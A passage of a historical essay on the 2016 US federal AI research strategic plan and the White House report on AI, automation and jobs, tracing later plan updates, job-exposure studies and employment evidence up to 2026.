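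The Association for the Advancement of AI had asked for such a field and for money to support it, but the council's recommendation included no funding. Ten years later, the large developers test their models for dangerous abilities and publish long safety reports, but they still have no theory that reliably predicts how a new model will behave. By the council's description, the field is somewhere around the middle stage.

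### The research plan

*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the other October document from the National Science and Technology Council, dealt with paying for research. On 15 June 2016 the AI subcommittee asked NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, to prepare it. NITRD set up a task force under Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA, the intelligence agencies' office for high-risk research. Its members, who had four months to prepare the plan, came from other agencies that fund or use AI, including DARPA, NASA and the National Security Agency.

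The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015, and preliminary estimates put the 2016 figure at $1.2 billion. The case for spending more was that companies do too little basic research, because they pay the whole cost but share the benefits with competitors and the public. The October report cited estimates that the best level of research and development spending for economic growth was two to four times the actual level. These estimates covered research of all kinds, so they are little help in judging how much AI in particular needed.

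The task force also cited two historical examples. Researchers laid the foundations of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) in the 1960s, and it took more than 30 years to become useful. Apple's assistant Siri grew out of a DARPA project.

The plan has seven strategies:

1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
2. Develop effective ways for people and AI to work together.
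3. Understand and address AI's ethical, legal and social effects.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Develop shared data sets and environments for training and testing.
6. Measure AI through standards and benchmarks.
7. Find out how many AI researchers the country needs.

The plan gives an example of people and AI working together. In a 2016 contest to find breast cancer in images of lymph nodes, an AI system had an error rate of 7.5 percent and a pathologist 3.5 percent. Combining the two lowered the rate to 0.5 percent.

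The plan made only two recommendations: to create a framework for coordinating research under the first six strategies, and to study how to build up the research workforce. It set no budgets and left each agency to choose its own projects.

General AI appears under the first strategy as a goal that would need long, sustained research. The council was telling policymakers not to worry much about general AI while proposing that the government help create it. The task force meant to concentrate on work that industry was unlikely to do, but it misjudged industry here, since companies such as Google and OpenAI paid for most of the work that led to today's general-purpose models. The argument that industry will underinvest is stronger for safety research, which is harder to sell. The Future of Life Institute had made this point in its comments to OSTP, and OpenAI had suggested public funding for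 work on systems that learn what their users value.

### What the plan says about safety

Strategy 4 begins with four reasons why AI is hard to make safe. The world contains too many situations to test. Systems that keep learning after release may change in unpredictable ways. Programmers may fail to translate what they want into a precise goal. People respond differently to the same system, which can affect its safety.

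Most of the research the plan proposes concerns ordinary systems. Doctors need to know why a program suggests a diagnosis, but methods that people can interpret, such as decision trees, are generally less accurate than deep learning. Developers need to check both that a system meets its formal specification and that it does what its users need, since it can do one without the other. They also have to guard against attackers who contaminate the training data or wear something that fools a face-recognition program.

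The strategy ends with a short passage on long-term safety. It says AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software substantially modifies itself without human programmers. The task force asked for research on four protections: systems that monitor whether their behaviour still fits the designers' original goals, ways to confine a system during evaluation, methods for learning what users value, and values that a system provably cannot change by modifying itself.

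This was only two sentences, but it put the concerns of groups like MIRI into a federal research plan when many AI researchers regarded them as science fiction. Those concerns have since become practical questions. In 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading developers, though people still direct the work, and nobody has the kind of proof the task force wanted.

### Did the plan influence China?

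In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, and some commentators have suggested that the American documents influenced it. Chinese officials had nine months to read them, and both countries' plans call for basic research, technical standards, more trained specialists and work on safety and ethics.

But China's interest in AI was older than the American reports. Its government had issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, two months after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game that originated in China. The American research plan itself showed that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers published on deep learning. China's 2017 plan also aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion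 yuan. The American plan had no such targets. Some American influence on the Chinese plan's research sections is plausible, but similar contents and timing are weak evidence for it, because two governments that consult the same scientific literature could easily arrive at similar lists.

### Later versions of the plan

The first Trump administration kept the research plan. In May 2018 it set up a Select Committee on AI, whose members were more senior than those of the AI subcommittee. The subcommittee continued at least until that September, when NITRD still listed it while asking for public comments on updating the plan. The June 2019 update kept all seven strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships between government and business.

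A law that took effect in January 2021 required a committee of agencies to coordinate AI research and update its strategic plan at least every three years. The law also created a National AI Initiative Office in the White House, with Parker as its first director. Matheny became president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, in 2022.

The Biden administration's May 2023 update added a ninth strategy, on international collaboration. In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked for comments on a new plan. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, said the coming research plan should prioritize controlling AI systems, making them robust and understanding how they work. Parker and Matheny's task force had covered all three in Strategy 4.

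## The December report on jobs and the economy

The research plan set out how the government could help produce more AI. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), wanted more AI for economic reasons. At the New York workshop on 7 July 2016, he said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough" of it.

He was thinking of productivity, the amount workers produce per hour. In the United States it had grown by 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995, but only 1.0 percent a year in the decade after 2005. Over ten years, the first rate raises output per hour by 28 percent and the second by about 10 percent, so slower growth leaves much less room for wages to rise. Productivity growth had slowed in 30 of 31 advanced economies, partly because companies were investing less and partly because technology was contributing less. AI was still too new to have made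 a measurable difference.

The Executive Office of the President's December report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), included this argument. Furman signed the report with John Holdren and Megan Smith of OSTP, Domestic Policy Council director Cecilia Muñoz, and National Economic Council director Jeffrey Zients. The two councils coordinate the president's domestic and economic policies, so the five could make proposals well outside science policy, such as on the minimum wage and capital gains tax.

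### Who would lose

The officials did not predict how many jobs AI would destroy. They thought it might have no large new effects or might cause a serious shock, and that nobody could tell which from the evidence available in 2016. They were more confident that less-skilled workers would lose out, because they expected AI to continue skill-biased technical change, which raises demand for more-skilled workers relative to less-skilled ones. Computers had done this for decades, replacing filing clerks and switchboard operators while making people who solve problems for a living more productive. Factory machines had the opposite effect in the 19th century, when they let less-skilled workers replace trained weavers.

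The officials thought their forecast could be wrong because skilled workers had become expensive, which gave inventors more to gain from machines that let lower-paid workers do the same job. Tax software, for example, already let less-trained preparers replace accountants in some cases.

The forecast relied mainly on two studies, which produced very different estimates of the number of jobs at risk. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk over the next decade or two. They rated 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used nine features of those occupations, such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion they require, to predict the risk for 702 occupations, as Steele and Cruz explain in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). Researchers writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries,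 put only 9 percent of jobs at high risk. They looked at the tasks that individual workers said they did. People with the same job title often do different things, and a machine that can do some of their tasks may not be able to do the rest.

Even the higher figure is less alarming next to the normal turnover of the American economy. Every three months, shrinking or closing businesses cut about 6 percent of jobs, and other businesses created slightly more. Losing 47 percent of jobs evenly over 20 years would mean losing about 0.6 percent every three months, which would raise the usual losses by a tenth. Over ten years, it would raise them by a fifth. The officials warned that the losses might not be spread evenly. If they came quickly, or hit occupations that people find hard to leave, many workers would not recover. American workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed or moved were still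 earning at least 10 percent less a decade later.

The CEA sorted Frey and Osborne's occupations by pay. It reported that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more. The officials described these figures as shares of jobs, but the CEA's chart labelled them median probabilities of automation, and Furman (2017) repeated that label in *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation*. Both readings show a much greater risk for low-paid jobs than for high-paid ones, but if the label is correct, 83 percent is the chance that a typical low-paid job could be automated, not the share of such jobs at risk.

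The OECD study found a similar pattern, with 44 percent of American workers who had not finished high school in highly automatable jobs, against 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree. Furman took this agreement as a sign that the pattern was fairly certain. But the OECD researchers had started from Frey and Osborne's ratings of what machines could do, as Felten, Raj and Seamans noted in *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries* (2017). The agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because if those ratings were wrong about which skills were safe from automation, both studies would be wrong in the same way.

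### The driving jobs

The CEA made its own estimate for one technology, self-driving vehicles. It took the number of jobs in each driving occupation and multiplied it by a replacement weight, the share of those jobs that the vehicles might threaten or substantially alter. For drivers of heavy trucks the weight was 0.8 to 1.0:

1,678,280 × 0.8 = about 1,342,620 jobs

1,678,280 × 1.0 = 1,678,280 jobs

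| Occupation | Jobs in May 2015 | Weight | Jobs threatened or altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 0.8–1.0 | 1,342,620–1,678,280 |
| Light-truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 0.2–0.6 | 165,300–495,910 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 505,560 | 0.3–0.4 | 151,670–202,220 |
| Self-employed (Uber and Lyft) drivers | 364,000 | 0.9–1.0 | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 0.6–1.0 | 108,580–180,960 |
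| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 0.6–1.0 | 101,170–168,620 |
| Total | 3,723,930 | | 2.2–3.1 million |

The weights depend on what else a driver does. The CEA gave school bus drivers a low weight because someone has to look after the children even if the bus drives itself. It left out people such as travelling salespeople, who drive only part of the time and could work while the car drove.

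The CEA based the weights on job descriptions, case studies and surveys of technology, but it did not show how it reached each weight. This omission matters most for heavy-truck drivers, who account for more than half of the total. If they had the same weight as delivery drivers, the range would fall to between 1.2 and 2.4 million jobs.

The CEA cautioned that the estimate leaves out any new jobs that self-driving vehicles create. It also put no date on the estimate, because people may take years or decades to adopt a technology after it becomes possible.

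### Three strategies

The officials proposed three strategies: investing in AI, educating and training people for future jobs, and helping workers through the transition while making sure workers shared in the gains. Under the first strategy, they wanted federal research money, a larger and more diverse AI workforce, and competition. They worried that a company with most of a market's customer data could use AI to improve its products faster than any newcomer.

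The second strategy was to improve preschools and high schools, offer two free years of community college, and train far more adults. The United States spent 0.1 percent of GDP on programmes such as job training and placement, while other OECD countries spent 0.6 percent on average. Raising federal training money from $3 billion to $18 billion a year would match the share of GDP that Germany spent. At $6,000 a person, the increase would pay to retrain another 2.5 million people a year. The largest federal programme was then training about 175,000.

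The third strategy covered a wide range of other policies that affect workers' incomes. Fewer than one in three unemployed Americans received unemployment benefits, so the officials wanted wider coverage and longer payments. They also wanted wage insurance, which would replace up to half of what a displaced worker lost by taking a lower-paid job. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 a year to $40,000 could receive up to $5,000. Other proposals included a higher minimum wage, stronger unions and higher taxes on investment income.

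Obama had already proposed many of these policies, and the officials admitted that most "would be important regardless of AI-driven automation". The October report had made the same argument about general AI. The argument is stronger here, because a truck driver who loses a job needs help whether the cause is AI or foreign competition. But for a shock much larger than past ones, the officials suggested only that policymakers might explore job-creation schemes, more training and a stronger safety net.

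### The end of work and a basic income

In a box headed "The End of Work?", the officials considered whether AI might replace most human labour. Earlier machines had mostly replaced muscle or routine calculation, and people had moved to work that needed intelligence. If machines had intelligence too, people might have no other work to move to. The gains might then go to a very small group of owners and stars, and society might need a way to distribute income other than wages. The officials called this scenario speculative and included it to encourage discussion.

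In his New York speech, which the December report quotes at length, Furman opposed replacing existing benefits with a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. He did not expect automation to make most people unemployable, but he expected some to lack the skills for the new jobs or to have trouble finding them. He considered training and job-search help more direct remedies for these problems. He did not want a policy "premised on giving up on the possibility of workers' remaining employed".

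In 2017 Furman added an argument about fairness. A government with $10,000 to spend on ten people could give $5,000 each to the two poorest. If it shared the money equally instead, everyone would get $1,000 and the two poorest would each be $4,000 worse off. To avoid this, it would have to raise much more in tax. This is a strong argument against replacing benefits with a basic income of the same total cost, but it doesn't apply to a basic income added to existing benefits. Furman's argument about jobs assumes that enough jobs will exist, which "The End of Work?" put in doubt.

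### Objections and the new administration

Ten days after the report came out, *The Future of Work Part 2* (2016), a post on the blog emptywheel, criticized it for not defining AI and for its "weak wording and plenty of caveats". The post also pointed out that the driving estimate left out indirect job losses, such as those at roadside restaurants, and that officials did not estimate the number of new jobs. The CEA had only described four kinds of new work: using AI, developing it, supervising it, and adapting things like roads and traffic laws to it. The post questioned whether many of these jobs would suit people with only a high school education.

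The point about knock-on losses is correct, so even 3.1 million was not an upper limit. The lack of numbers for new jobs is easier to excuse, because the CEA could count truck drivers, but any figure for occupations that didn't exist yet would have been little more than a guess.

When the report came out, the officials had a month left in office, and most of their proposals needed money or laws from a Republican Congress. The new administration was much less worried about AI's effect on jobs. On 24 March 2017 Donald Trump's treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that AI would not take people's jobs for "50-100 more years", according to Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017). He did not count self-driving cars as AI because they used technology that already existed, according to Engadget's *Treasury secretary doesn't see AI as a threat to jobs* (2017).

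Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary, compared this view to denying climate change. Murray (2017) replied in *Give Mnuchin a Break* that Mnuchin had clearly meant human-like AI, which many experts thought was at least 50 years away, and that he had twice called for investment in education and training. Murray's reading explains Mnuchin's date, but the question had been about jobs, and none of the jobs in the CEA's table depended on human-like AI.

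### Felten's measure of exposure

Ed Felten, who had co-chaired the AI subcommittee, later studied AI and jobs with the business scholars Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much it uses abilities that AI is also acquiring. They did not try to predict which jobs would disappear, and they left open whether AI would replace workers or help them.

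Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, describe the method:

1. Take ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 human abilities, such as oral expression and arm-hand steadiness.
2. Ask members of the public how closely each use relates to each ability, and add up the scores to get each ability's exposure.
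3. Average these exposures for each occupation, giving more weight to abilities that the occupation needs more often and that matter more to it.

If a job used only two abilities, one with an exposure of 6 and a weight of 3, the other with an exposure of 1 and a weight of 1, its score would be (6 × 3 + 1 × 1) / (3 + 1) = 4.75.

The results changed as AI developed. In their rougher 2017 version, Felten and colleagues simulated advances in image recognition, speech recognition and video-game playing. Transport jobs were among the most affected in each simulation, much as the CEA would have expected. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, they counted only language modelling. Telemarketers were the most exposed, followed by university teachers of English, foreign languages and history, and exposure was generally higher in better-paid occupations.

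Newer models reverse the pattern in the December report. Steele and Cruz compared six measures and found that Frey and Osborne's risk estimates fall steeply as pay rises, while exposure rises with pay in all four models published since 2020, most strongly in Felten's. High exposure does not necessarily mean a high risk of losing the job. A telemarketer might be replaced by a bot or could use its prompts to sell more, and the exposure score would be the same in either case.

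### What has happened to jobs

The mass unemployment that some commenters feared in 2016 has not arrived. Around that time, a writer at the think tank ITIF bet that in June 2025 American unemployment would be below 7.5 percent and more than 60 percent of adults would be working or looking for work. He won, according to ITIF's *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment. This evidence is consistent with the December report, which predicted that some jobs would be created and others lost.

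The best evidence of harm concerns young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records up to June 2026. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grown by about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

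Researchers still disagree about what caused the fall in entry-level hiring. People can often do exposed jobs from home, and remote work makes it harder to train beginners. Some researchers think this explains the fall better than AI does, while *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports that others find no distinct decline in junior hiring since language models appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after allowing for remote work, but it shrank when they allowed for education, and some of the differences began before people used generative AI widely. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, and the losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, so AI is probably part of the explanation, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how large a part.

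If AI is the reason some young workers have fallen behind, the officials were right that it would hurt some workers much more than others but mostly wrong about which ones. They expected it to hurt people with little education. These young workers are instead in occupations that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which language models have also learned. Experience, which is also a skill, seems to have protected older workers in the same occupations.

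The officials also expected that jobs requiring creativity would thrive, but by 2025 creative thinking was among the most common uses of both ChatGPT and Claude. Their predictions about social skills and dexterity were more accurate. Steele and Cruz found that people rarely used either system for caring, negotiating or managing others, and that health care offered the best combination of high pay and low exposure to AI.

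The mistake also affects the policies. The gap among young workers comes mainly from companies hiring fewer of them, not from layoffs. Unemployment benefits and wage insurance are for people who have lost a job, so they do little for graduates who haven't found their first job.

Driverless cars have spread more slowly than language models. In 2026 Waymo, Google's sister company, was giving roughly half a million driverless rides a week. If a full-time driver gives about 100 rides a week, that is the work of about 5,000 drivers, or roughly 1 percent of the taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers in the CEA's table. Heavy trucks matter far more to the estimate, but Aurora, a self-driving-truck company, began regular driverless deliveries in Texas only in 2025, with very few trucks. The CEA was right to warn that adoption might take decades. The officials had named drivers and cashiers as the workers who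 would be affected "at a minimum", but entry-level office workers may well have been affected before drivers.

### Furman's later views

A year after the December report, Furman still thought the economy had too little automation. He also rejected the usual reassurance that people have always found new work after technological change. He worried "that this time could be the same", because in recent decades many less-skilled Americans had kept their jobs only at lower relative wages and others had stopped working. The share of men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work had fallen from 98 percent in the 1950s to 89 percent in 2016. Economists expected displaced workers to find jobs eventually, but he pointed out that this could take decades.

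Furman has since taken the possibility of a much larger change more seriously. In July 2026 he signed *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement organised by Brynjolfsson and three other economists and published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The signatories warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and listed "large-scale job displacement" among the risks, according to Axios. Furman still believes that policy can affect the outcome. In May 2026 he wrote an article for Harvard's graduating students, *AI Is Not Our Destiny. You Are* (2026), whose title is close to a heading in the December report, "Technology is Not Destiny".
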